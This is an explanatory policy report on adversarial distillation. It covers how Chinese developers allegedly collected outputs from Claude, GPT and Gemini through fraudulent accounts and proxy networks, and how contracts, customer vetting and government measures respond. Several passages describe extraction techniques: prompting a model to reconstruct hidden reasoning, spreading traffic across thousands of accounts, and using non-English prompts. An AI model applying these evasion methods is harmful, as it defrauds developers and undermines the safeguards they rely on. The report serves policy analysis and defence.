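# Government and industry policy responses to adversarial distillation

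## What adversarial distillation is and where policy can act on it

Adversarial distillation is training one AI model on the outputs of another whose developer forbids it, usually through concealed or fraudulent access. Distillation itself is an ordinary technique in which a developer (a company that trains AI models and offers access to them) uses the answers of a strong model, the teacher, to train a weaker model, the student, to answer in the same way. The dispute is about extraction campaigns, which are organised efforts to collect a rival's answers at scale for this purpose. American developers have accused Chinese companies of running such campaigns since early 2025, and the US government made the same accusation in April 2026.

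The teacher models in these disputes are closed, so users can query them only through a service run by the developer or a partner. Many of the student models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. What a student model learns from its teacher can therefore spread well beyond the company that trained the student.

### From a query to a trained student

A team that wants its model to improve at a skill such as writing mathematical proofs first writes or generates thousands of problems of that kind. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, lists mathematical and scientific reasoning among the common targets in its brief *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). The team's software sends the problems to the teacher through an API (application programming interface, the channel through which software sends requests to a model and receives answers)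 and stores each answer with its question. The team removes the poor answers and trains the student on the remaining pairs. Training adjusts the student's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until the student is likely to answer those questions as the teacher did and, if the collection is broad enough, to answer similar questions as the teacher would.

Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other records, describes a small case that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported in November 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with a second OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 bilingual training examples. They then used these examples to further train Qwen2.5-72B, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. A former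 Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method was attractive because the answer to one expensive query could be used repeatedly.

An answer is more useful for distillation when it comes with its reasoning trace, the intermediate working a model writes before it answers, because the student can then learn the method as well as the result. Google normally shows users only a summary of the trace. Distillation campaigns try to get around such limits. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek gave Anthropic's model Claude a finished answer and asked it to imagine the reasoning behind it and write that out step by step. DeepSeek also used Claude to grade answers against a rubric. Such grades are useful in reinforcement learning, where a model makes many attempts and training reinforces those that score well. A student trained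 this way may never see the teacher's own answers, but the teacher's grades still shape what it learns.

Distillation does not copy the teacher's parameters, which stay on its developer's servers. In her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Helen Toner (2026), who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, stressed that distillation cannot "steal" a model wholesale. She described it as a way to speed up or skip certain phases of development, above all creating training data. The student's developer still needs chips, engineers and a capable model to start from.

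### Permitted uses and the disputed one

Developers routinely distil their own models. Toner noted that Google's Gemini Flash models are distilled from larger Gemini models, and that customers buy them because they are faster and cheaper. Some developers also allow others to distil their models. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, pointed to the distillation tools that OpenAI offers its enterprise customers. Academics distil commercial models for research, and Toner said most people in the field consider this legitimate as long as the resulting model does not compete with the original.

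Distillation is adversarial when it is done without permission, usually with some concealment, though the training procedure can be identical to that of authorized distillation. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, so a developer in Beijing that wants Claude's answers has to get them under another name. The Shanghai project is harder to classify because the researchers published what they had done, but the student model belonged to a company that competes with OpenAI, whose terms restrict, with some exceptions, the use of its output to develop competing models.

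### Why one request looks harmless and a campaign does not

Anthropic published an approximation of a prompt it had received, which asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and deliver insights "grounded in real data", with complete and transparent reasoning. Any consultancy might send a prompt like this for ordinary work. Anthropic became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all targeting the same narrow skill.

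A single account's activity may reveal very little about a distillation campaign. According to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Anthropic in June 2026 accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of a campaign that used more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Spread evenly over 45 days, that is about 26 exchanges per account per day, which would be unremarkable for one programmer. Detecting the campaign requires comparing accounts and noticing their shared payment methods, synchronised timing and repeated prompts.

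The people behind such campaigns know this, so they spread out their traffic. Many buy access from a proxy service, which hides the real user by relaying requests through accounts it controls. Anthropic described one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests.

### The disclosures of February 2026

Most of the public numbers date from February 2026. On 23 February, Anthropic announced that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

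| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What the prompts sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading against rubrics, censorship-safe answers to political questions |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision, later also reasoning traces |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding by software agents, tool use |

DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for about 1 per cent of the total, and MiniMax for nearly four fifths. But the number of exchanges is a poor measure of their value, and DeepSeek's 150,000 were still thirty times the number of o1 answers that the Shanghai researchers started from. Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still under way. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

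Both the figures and the judgements about which organisation was behind each campaign come from Anthropic. It expressed high confidence in these attributions, citing internet addresses, technical data attached to the requests and, in some cases, corroboration from other companies. It also matched some of the Moonshot traffic to the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check the number of exchanges or how many were meant for training. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which favours penalties, concedes that the debate had so far rested on disclosures by the targeted companies.

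OpenAI had made a similar complaint on 12 February, in a memo to the House Select Committee on China. It accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American capabilities and reported "new, obfuscated methods" for evading OpenAI's defences, according to Bloomberg's account in Taipei Times (2026).

On the same day, Google Threat Intelligence Group published its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning in languages other than English. Google said its systems had recognised the attempt in real time. The report attributed extraction attempts to researchers and private companies around the world without naming any, although later summaries, including Toner's, tend to present all three disclosures as complaints about Chinese companies.

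### The case for acting and the replies

Developers and officials give three reasons to intervene. The first is lost investment. A competitor that trains on a rival's answers gets part of the benefit of expensive research without paying for it, which Google calls a form of intellectual property theft. The second reason is that distillation weakens export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China to slow Chinese AI development, but a company that collects Claude's answers gains some of the capabilities those chips would have helped it build. Existing controls do not cover distillation, as Osmonbekov (2026) pointed out in Fortune. The third reason is safety. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and it argues that a student model is unlikely to retain such safeguards, though the February disclosure includes no test of a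 student model.

When US Commerce Department officials raised the issue in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard method of AI development, according to the Reuters review, but said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft. Distillation is not in itself illegal, and the American companies' allegations in February primarily concerned a breach of their terms of service. Critics also say these companies built their own models on other people's work. *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (Ars Technica, 2026) called Google's talk of theft "a somewhat loaded position" for that reason, and the headline of Lichtenberg's *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (2026) included the mocking phrase "How the turn tables".

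The charge of hypocrisy weakens the complaint about lost investment, but not the concerns about chips or weapons, and the fact that other developers also distil does not justify using 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The more serious disagreement is over how much distillation matters. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner, looking only at public information, thought it unlikely to be the primary factor. A later article, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), which also carried Reuters reporting, gives the official's view some support. It reports that the Chinese developer Z.AI fell behind schedule with its next flagship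 model partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved. That claim comes from one unnamed person, and a delay of some months is consistent with either view.

### Six points at which policy can act

Between the teacher's developer and the eventual users of the student there are six places where a company or a government can intervene.

1. The contract. A developer can forbid customers to train competing models on its outputs. This costs little and gives it grounds to close accounts or sue, but a customer who signed up under a false name has little to fear from either.
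2. The customer. A developer can refuse customers from certain countries, or those whose ultimate parent (the company at the top of the chain of ownership) sits in one. To know whom it is dealing with, it needs know-your-customer (KYC) checks, procedures for establishing who a customer is, who owns it and whether its conduct fits what it said. Honest customers bear most of the inconvenience.
3. The intermediary. Cloud platforms, resellers, aggregators and proxy services all stand between developers and users. A developer that checks its own customers carefully gains little if a reseller does not. Warnings passed between companies matter most here, since one campaign can run across several platforms.
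4. The outputs in circulation. Once someone has collected a teacher's answers, they can publish or sell them, and a student's developer can train on the collection without sending the teacher a single request. There is then no account to close.
5. The foreign company. Governments can name it, protest to its government, impose sanctions or put it on the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of foreign parties to which exports of US goods, software and technology need a licence. These measures reach companies that no American contract binds, and they depend heavily on sound attribution.
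6. The finished model. A government can keep a distilled model out of its own offices and contracts. It cannot recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

### Main events, January 2025 to November 2026

- January 2025: DeepSeek releases its reasoning model R1. OpenAI begins privately raising concerns about distillation shortly afterwards.
- July 2025: The Trump administration publishes its AI Action Plan, which, in the reading of Fudan University, proposes a centre for sharing warnings partly in order to curb "adversarial data distillation".
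- 12 February 2026: OpenAI sends its memo to the House Select Committee on China, and Google publishes its report.
- 23 February 2026: Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax.
- 22 April 2026: The House Foreign Affairs Committee advances the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill against foreign extraction campaigns.
- 23 April 2026: The White House issues NSTM-4, a memorandum that, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* reported, blames mostly China-based actors. A day later the State Department reportedly tells its diplomats to warn foreign governments.
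- June 2026: Anthropic accuses operators affiliated with Alibaba of the largest campaign known until then.
- July 2026: American and Chinese officials discuss distillation in Chengdu. On 23 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatens sanctions and Entity List designations; four days later, according to China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026), China calls on the United States to stop politicising technology and trade.
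- September 2026: The National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issue a joint advisory. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, as Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, reported on 9 September.
- October 2026: Anthropic restricts customers from altering the earlier part of a conversation, a way of extracting reasoning. By the middle of the month, CTB with Zhou Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, finds no Entity List designation over distillation.
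- 19 November 2026: A Commerce Department rule takes effect that limits Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that it requires a licence to supply such chips to data centres anywhere that provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China.

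## Forbidding it by contract: terms of service and model licences

Anyone who opens an account with a developer accepts its terms of service, which in most cases are the only rules forbidding distillation. A developer can make the ban as broad as its customers will tolerate. Enforcing it is harder, because a contract binds only the people who agreed to it and the developer has to show how much it lost from the breach.

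### What the terms forbid

OpenAI forbids its business customers to use output to develop AI models that compete with its products and services. It used this wording in May 2025 and kept it in the edition that the US government's purchasing agency approved on 30 April 2026. The general agreement now in force took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which archives companies' terms.

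Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* prohibit using Claude "to build a competing product or service", including by training competing models. ConductAtlas dates these terms to 17 June 2025. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* contained a similar ban in April 2025, and ConductAtlas still listed it in May 2026.

xAI's business customers now contract with SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI). SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), updated on 27 October, forbid them to train any AI system on output unless their order form allows it. Meta offers its Llama models for download, so it relies on a licence. The Llama 4 licence of April 2025 lets users train other models on Llama's answers if they follow a naming rule.

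| Developer | Training forbidden | Exceptions or conditions | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, business | competing models | classifiers and similar tools kept in-house; fine-tuning through OpenAI's own service | in force 1 January 2026 |
| Anthropic, business | competing models (and building any competing product) | Anthropic's permission | in force 17 June 2025 |
| Google, Gemini API | models that compete with its services | none in the clause | April 2025, still listed May 2026 |
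| SpaceXSI (xAI), enterprise | any AI system | whatever the order form allows | updated 27 October 2026 |
| Meta, Llama 4 | none | a distributed model's name must begin with "Llama" | April 2025 |

### The drafter's choices

A ban on training any model is the easiest to apply, since the developer needs to show only that its output was used in the training. It also covers a hospital that uses a few thousand answers to train a program for sorting letters. Google began with such a ban in its *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* (2023), which forbade customers to develop "machine learning models or related technology", and later narrowed it to competing models. xAI's general terms are also narrower than its enterprise terms. ConductAtlas summarises the general terms as a ban on competing models and services.

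A ban on training "competing" models doesn't cover the hospital, but its scope is open to argument because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic defines the word in its business terms. If a bank uses a developer's answers to train its own coding assistant and never sells it, the bank might not seem to compete with anyone, but it will buy less from that developer.

Anthropic's *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* gives tools for summarising, searching and sorting text as examples of permitted uses, and general-purpose chatbots as an example of a prohibited one. Other parts of the guidance are hard to reconcile with these examples. It requires written permission to train AI models at all. It also prohibits using outputs as "training targets", which is the ordinary way to train a summariser, so a careful customer would ask for permission even for a tool on the permitted list.

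A less obvious choice is whether to forbid a purpose for accessing the service or a use of its output. Suppose a company collects a year of customer-service answers for ordinary reasons and then decides to train a general chatbot on them. OpenAI's wording clearly covers this because it restricts what customers do with the output. Anthropic's wording restricts why customers access the service, so the customer could argue that it had no such plan when it collected the answers. Anthropic's help page would count against that argument, but Anthropic does not list the page among the documents that form the contract.

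OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no general exception for research in their business terms. OpenAI's exceptions depend on the kind of model, so a university that trains a general-purpose chatbot has no more freedom than a company. A research exception would need some limit on how the finished model is shared or used, since a competitor could download it if the university published it.

The drafter must also decide who is liable for whose conduct, because the person querying the model is often using an app built by the developer's customer. OpenAI makes its customers promise not to permit forbidden uses by their end users, and it holds them liable for affiliates that share their account. SpaceXSI requires customers to impose equally protective terms on their end users, but it also states that it has no direct contract with those users. If one of them extracts answers, SpaceXSI can pursue only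 the customer under the contract. That remedy works against a bank but not against a reseller with no assets. Cloud platforms can close part of the gap by repeating the developer's terms, as AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* does with Anthropic's ban.

### Licences for open-weight models

An open-weight model runs on the user's machines, so its developer cannot see the prompts or cut off access by closing an account. Some developers do not try to restrict how the outputs are used. DeepSeek released R1 under the permissive MIT licence and expressly allowed distillation. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025 under the similarly permissive Apache 2.0 licence, which allows distillation, although OpenAI forbids it for its closed models.

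Others attach conditions. Alibaba's licence for Qwen2.5-72B, the student in the Shanghai experiment, allows training on the model's outputs but requires anyone who distributes the result to credit Qwen prominently. Google's terms for Gemma 3 (2025) treat a model distilled from Gemma's answers as a derivative of Gemma, so Google's restrictions on use also apply to the new model. xAI's 2025 open-weight licence is much stricter and forbids training any other general-purpose model on the outputs, even for researchers who may otherwise use the model freely.

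Meta has become more permissive. Its licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 forbade using the models' output to improve any other large language model, but it replaced that ban with the naming rule when it released Llama 3.1 in July 2024.

Such conditions are strongest if copyright protects the model's parameters, because users then need the licence. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that copyright largely does not protect parameters or outputs. If they are right, the developer can sue only for breach of contract, and only those who accepted the licence. Users who pass copies along may never have accepted it.

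### Closing the account

In practice, developers respond to breaches by cutting off access. Anthropic may suspend a customer once it reasonably believes that the customer is breaking the ban, and it owes nothing for the resulting losses. Ending the contract for breach takes longer because the customer first gets 30 days to fix the problem. OpenAI can also suspend customers for breach, but its terms for US government buyers allow suspension only for legal reasons or a security emergency.

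The best-known use of this remedy was against another American developer, OpenAI. On 1 August 2025 Wired reported that Anthropic had withdrawn OpenAI's API access to Claude. OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and was comparing it with its own models on coding, writing and safety. Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff had also been using its coding tools ahead of the launch of GPT-5, in direct violation of the terms. OpenAI replied that evaluating other companies' systems was standard in the industry. It said it respected the decision but found it disappointing because its own API remained open to Anthropic.

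Anthropic's ban extends to building a competing product, which can include engineers using Claude to write ordinary software. Its complaint against OpenAI depends on that breadth, because Anthropic did not publicly accuse OpenAI of training on Claude's answers. Anthropic also said it would continue to give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, but the ban contains no such exception. OpenAI's objection therefore has some merit, because a rival reading the clause could not tell where permitted testing ended and forbidden development began.

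The cutoff was easy to carry out because OpenAI had used Claude under its own name. An organisation with thousands of fraudulent accounts can replace the ones that are closed and carry on.

### Damages and judgments

Damages would be a stronger deterrent, but the teacher's developer would have to prove its loss. It must show that its model's answers were used to train the student, that they improved the student, and that customers left as a result. The student's developer can reply that the improvement came from its own engineers or from another teacher. Evidence may also be missing, because SpaceXSI offers a setting under which it keeps no logs of questions and answers for any purpose, including safety. A campaign that gained access to this setting would leave little evidence for an arbitrator or judge.

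The developers' own terms limit what they can recover. Anthropic's terms exclude lost profits and cap damages at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, with no exception for a breach of the training ban. Anthropic attributed one campaign, with 28.8 million exchanges through some 25,000 accounts, to operators affiliated with Alibaba. If each exchange cost two cents, the accounts paid $576,000 in total, or an average of about $23 each. Under the cap, Anthropic could recover at most that $576,000, and only if it proved that one customer was behind every account. If it could prove this for only a hundred accounts, the maximum would be about $2,300.

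Anthropic may be able to avoid the cap by pleading fraud, based on the false names, as well as breach. California's Supreme Court held in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025) that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury, although it can do so for a pure breach of contract. OpenAI has less need of this argument because its May 2025 agreement allows recovery of lost profits for breach of the training ban and lifts the cap for wilful misconduct, which would very likely include a deliberate extraction campaign. SpaceXSI also lifts its cap for fraud and wilful misconduct, but it requires claims to be brought within two years and a day of the event, even if the campaign stayed hidden for longer.

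Henderson and Lemley doubt that a court would enforce the ban itself, especially clauses that restrain competition. One difficulty is that federal copyright law displaces state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. In 2022 a federal appeals court in New York rejected the lyrics site Genius's contract claim against Google on this ground, although Genius's terms forbade commercial copying. Other courts have been more willing to enforce such contracts. A developer would argue that its ban goes beyond copying because it governs how customers use a paid service. Another difficulty is that OpenAI and Anthropic choose California law for most customers outside Europe. California law is unusually strict about contracts that restrain trade, though its courts ask whether a restraint between two businesses is reasonable before striking it down.

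The choice between arbitration and court matters if the defendant is in China, because the United States and China have no treaty on enforcing each other's court judgments, and Chinese courts decide case by case whether to enforce American ones. But both countries have joined the New York Convention of 1958, which requires their courts to enforce foreign arbitration awards, with limited exceptions. OpenAI and Anthropic send most disputes to arbitration, so they could obtain an award with some prospect of enforcement in China. SpaceXSI sends its disputes to the courts of Wichita County, Texas, which is convenient for suing an American customer but much less convenient for collecting from a company in China.

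Even an arbitration award requires a defendant who agreed to arbitrate. A Chinese developer that bought access from a proxy service can say it never had an account. The company bringing the claim would then need enough evidence to show that the account holder acted on the Chinese developer's behalf.

An injunction, an order to stop, would avoid the problem of measuring damages. Both OpenAI and Anthropic keep the right to seek one in court. It could stop a company from selling a distilled model, but it would not affect copies already downloaded.

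### People who never agreed

If a customer collects 100,000 of a model's answers in breach of the developer's terms and publishes them, and another developer downloads them, the customer has broken its contract, but the other developer never accepted the terms and owes nothing under them. Anthropic forbids customers from supporting a third party's attempt to train a competing model. This strengthens its claim against the customer, who may be anonymous or unable to pay damages, but gives it no contract claim against the recipient.

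A recipient who knew of the contract and persuaded the customer to break it could be liable for interfering with it. That claim would be weak against someone who merely found the collection online. To take legal action against such a person, the teacher's developer needs a right that doesn't depend on an agreement.

### Copyright, trade secrets and computer misuse

Copyright binds even people who never accepted a developer's terms, but in the United States it requires a human author, as the federal appeals court in Washington confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). A person may own what they contributed by selecting or editing machine-written text, but the teacher's developer does neither when its model answers a customer's question. OpenAI and SpaceXSI also assign any rights they have in the output to the customer. Anthropic does so only if the customer complies with its terms, so it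 might keep the rights in answers that a distiller collected, but it would still have to show that those rights existed.

For a trade secret claim, the Defend Trade Secrets Act requires information that is valuable because it is secret, reasonable efforts to keep it secret, and acquisition by improper means such as misrepresentation. Fraudulent accounts help to show improper means. Secrecy is harder to show, because the developer sells the answers to anyone who pays, and both Anthropic and SpaceXSI define them as the customer's confidential information. Hidden reasoning traces are a better candidate, since developers withhold them, and the accumulated answers taken together may be too. In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court held that using software to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes from a competitor's public website could be misappropriation, even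 though each quote was public. But Compulife's quotes came from an existing database, while the answers a distiller collects don't exist until the distiller requests them. The Act also treats reverse engineering as lawful, and a defendant would argue that distillation is a form of it.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the authorisation they have. A paying customer has authorisation, and the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that people do not exceed it merely by accessing information they are entitled to and using it for a forbidden purpose. Breaking a training ban is therefore probably not enough to violate the Act. It is contested whether access obtained under a false name is authorised.

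The claim is stronger once the developer has told a particular company to stay out. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court found that a company broke the law by continuing to access Facebook after it had received a letter telling it to stop and had evaded a technical block. A developer that closes accounts and knows who is behind them therefore has good reason to send such a letter. In most civil cases, the developer must also show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Investigation costs can count towards this, but the commercial value of the model's answers probably cannot.

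These theories have rarely been tested against distillation. Henderson and Lemley found that developers had suspended some accounts, but that none had tried to enforce its terms through damages or an injunction. In a related dispute, the medical AI company OpenEvidence sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, in a Massachusetts federal court in February 2025. It alleged that Pathway had used another person's professional credentials and manipulative prompts to extract the hidden instructions behind OpenEvidence's product. Its claims covered trade secrets, computer misuse and breach of its terms. OpenEvidence had written the instructions itself and kept them secret, which makes its case easier than one about ordinary answers. Terms of service may still matter more to governments than to courts, since the Model Theft Act also relies on them.

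## Deciding which customers to refuse: countries, owners and parents

A developer that refuses a customer doesn't have to prove what the customer did with its model's answers. OpenAI and Anthropic both refuse customers in mainland China. Anthropic also refuses Chinese companies' subsidiaries in Singapore, while OpenAI and Google have both served some. A developer can choose among several tests of whether a customer counts as Chinese, and these can produce different results for the same company.

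### Seven tests and two customers

Two hypothetical software companies, ChainCo and TrioCo, are registered, run and staffed in Singapore. A Chinese parent owns 60 per cent of a Singapore holding company, which owns 60 per cent of ChainCo. Three unrelated Chinese companies each own 20 per cent of TrioCo, and its Singaporean founders own the other 40 per cent.

The simplest test is the user's location. OpenAI's *Supported countries and territories* warns that the company may suspend anyone who uses its services, or offers them to others, outside the listed places. OpenAI also blocks customers whose payment method is from an unsupported country. A location test stops an honest user in Shanghai, even one who works for a German carmaker, but it misses ChainCo, TrioCo and anyone in Shanghai who hides their location.

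The place of incorporation is easy to look up, but companies choose where to register. Alibaba's parent company is registered in the Cayman Islands, so a developer that checked only the place of incorporation would not count Alibaba as Chinese. The Chinese government does not treat registration as decisive either. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research institute, recounts that China's commerce ministry investigated Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company founded in China and registered in Singapore. Beijing then blocked the sale. Fortune (2026) reported that Manus's continued presence in China was enough for Beijing to claim jurisdiction.

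A headquarters test is based on where managers run the company. It covers Alibaba itself but not a subsidiary with its own managers and office in Singapore.

If the test is majority ownership, the result depends on how the developer counts. Multiplying the stakes gives the Chinese parent 36 per cent of ChainCo (0.6 × 0.6), which is less than half. If the developer goes tier by tier instead, it finds that the parent can outvote the holding company's other owners, and the holding company can outvote ChainCo's other owners. Multiplying measures the parent's share of the profits, but votes matter more for distillation because the developer wants to know who could order ChainCo's engineers to collect answers. With TrioCo, the developer must decide whether to add up the stakes of unrelated investors, who together hold 60 per cent but individually hold no more than 20.

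The Commerce Department's chip rule of November 2026 uses an ultimate-parent test. Under this test, ChainCo has a Chinese ultimate parent and TrioCo has no parent. Owners can also avoid the test by selling part of their stake. If ChainCo's Chinese parent cut its stake in the holding company from 60 to 49 per cent, it might no longer count as a parent, though it could remain by far the largest shareholder.

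A test of effective control covers that manoeuvre, because the developer also looks at board appointments, vetoes and contracts. For example, a shareholder with 30 per cent may appoint most of the board. But two careful reviewers can disagree about who controls a company, so a customer cannot easily predict what they will decide.

The last test is whether the customer is on a government list. This needs little more than a name check, but governments draw up their lists for other purposes. The Pentagon's 1260H list names companies that it says aid China's military. A company must operate directly or indirectly in the United States to be listed (Avcıoğlu, 2026, *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD to list of firms*), so a Chinese developer without American business would not be listed. The Pentagon also lists subsidiaries by name, and its June 2026 update added 17 parent companies and 48 subsidiaries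 of parents already listed, according to Mondaq's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities To The 1260H List*. A developer that checks only the customer's name would miss an unlisted subsidiary of a listed parent.

| Test | ChainCo (60% of 60%) | TrioCo (20% + 20% + 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| User's location | accept | accept |
| Place of incorporation | accept | accept |
| Headquarters | accept | accept |
| Majority ownership, stakes multiplied | accept (36%) | refuse only if stakes are added (60%) |
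| Majority ownership, tier by tier | refuse | refuse only if stakes are added (60%) |
| Ultimate parent | refuse | accept |
| Effective control | refuse | accept, unless the investors act together or have special rights |
| Government list, name check | accept unless ChainCo itself is listed | accept unless TrioCo itself is listed |

None of these tests depends on what business the owners are in. If TrioCo's three investors are pension funds, refusing it probably prevents no distillation. But if one investor trains AI models, its 20 per cent stake may be a better reason for caution than a supermarket chain's majority stake.

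### Anthropic's rule of September 2025

Anthropic already barred customers in China, but Chinese companies continued to use Claude through subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (4 September 2025) extended the ban to organisations, wherever they operate, "whose ownership structures subject them to control from jurisdictions" where Anthropic does not offer its products. This includes entities "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions".

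Anthropic's 50 per cent ownership threshold is one case of a broader control test, so Anthropic can also refuse a company in which a Chinese owner holds 40 per cent and appoints the board. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) described the rule more narrowly, as a ban on majority-owned companies. The threshold depends on where the owner is headquartered, so Alibaba's Cayman registration does not exempt its subsidiaries.

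Anthropic would refuse ChainCo because a Chinese parent plainly controls it. ChainCo could argue that its 36 per cent indirect Chinese ownership is below the threshold, since Anthropic's announcement does not explain how to calculate indirect ownership. TrioCo is harder to classify. Companies headquartered in China own 60 per cent of it, which is over the threshold if the announcement is read literally. But the announcement does not specify whether to add together the stakes of unrelated owners, and the founders may well be in control. If the three investors were private individuals, the threshold would not apply, because it counts only ownership by companies.

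Distillation was a secondary reason for Anthropic's change. In its announcement, Anthropic first argued that Chinese law can compel companies to share data and cooperate with intelligence services, and that subsidiaries could use Claude to build applications for the military. It then added that subsidiaries could use distillation to advance their own AI development. The concern about compelled cooperation supports a broader rule than the concern about distillation, because it applies to a Chinese-owned hotel chain as well as to an AI developer, and a hotel chain has little reason to distil Claude.

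The rule is also difficult to enforce. Anthropic acknowledged this in July 2026 and had begun closing workarounds the week before, according to InternetUA's *Дочірні структури китайських техгігантів мали доступ до моделей OpenAI та Google* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report.

### The Commerce Department's 50 per cent rule

On 30 September 2025, less than a month after Anthropic's announcement, the Commerce Department published an ownership test of its own, the Affiliates Rule. Until then, an export restriction on a listed company did not automatically extend to its legally separate subsidiaries. The rule extended it to any foreign company in which listed parties own at least 50 per cent. The rule doesn't govern whom developers may serve through an API, but it settles two questions that Anthropic's announcement leaves open.

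The rule adds together the stakes of restricted owners. As National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains, if two parties on the Entity List own 30 and 20 per cent of a company, the rule covers that company. A company that the rule covers also counts as a restricted owner. If ChainCo's Chinese parent were on the Entity List, the rule would cover the holding company and therefore ChainCo too. The rule would cover TrioCo if all three of its investors were listed, but not if only two were, because their combined stake would be 40 per cent.

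| | Anthropic's rule | Affiliates Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Whose ownership counts | companies headquartered in unsupported regions | parties on certain US government lists, and companies the rule already covers |
| Threshold | more than 50% | 50% or more |
| Control without majority ownership | covered | not covered |
| Separate stakes added together | not stated | yes |
| Subsidiaries in the United States | covered | not covered |

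The two rules differ on a joint venture that a Chinese and a Singaporean company own equally. The Chinese company's 50% stake meets the Commerce Department's threshold if that company is listed, but it falls just short of Anthropic's, so Anthropic would have to show Chinese control.

The Affiliates Rule is not in force in December 2026. Commerce suspended it for a year in November 2025. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) reports that on 9 November 2026 Commerce extended the suspension through 10 January 2027 without changing the rule. The rule will take effect again after that date unless Commerce acts. The suspension is part of a trade truce in which China, in exchange, suspended its restrictions on exporting rare earth minerals, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). Because the rule's ownership test depends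 on this truce, it is a weak basis for a developer's own policy, which has to apply every day.

### OpenAI and Google in Singapore and Hong Kong

On 10 July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Google had supplied advanced AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Both developers confirmed the sales. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* that they were legal. The United States had restricted access to a few frontier models but had no general ban on selling AI services to Chinese companies.

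All three parent companies were on the Pentagon's 1260H list. The Pentagon had added Tencent in 2025, and Alibaba and Baidu on 8 June 2026, about a month before the report. Mint's *Alibaba, Baidu and BYD are now US-designated military companies in a blacklist* reports that the Pentagon's stated reason for adding Alibaba and Baidu was their affiliation with China's industry ministry, which had nothing to do with distillation. The list restricts the Pentagon's own purchases, but it imposes no formal sanctions and does not forbid American companies to sell to the companies on it. It is also not one of the lists that count under the Affiliates Rule, so even if that rule had been in force, the parents' 1260H listing would not have brought these subsidiaries under it.

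Alibaba denies any military ties and sued in June to get off the list. On 26 October a federal judge barred the government from denying companies Pentagon contracts because they share lobbyists with Alibaba. Alibaba remains on the list while its case continues, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*.

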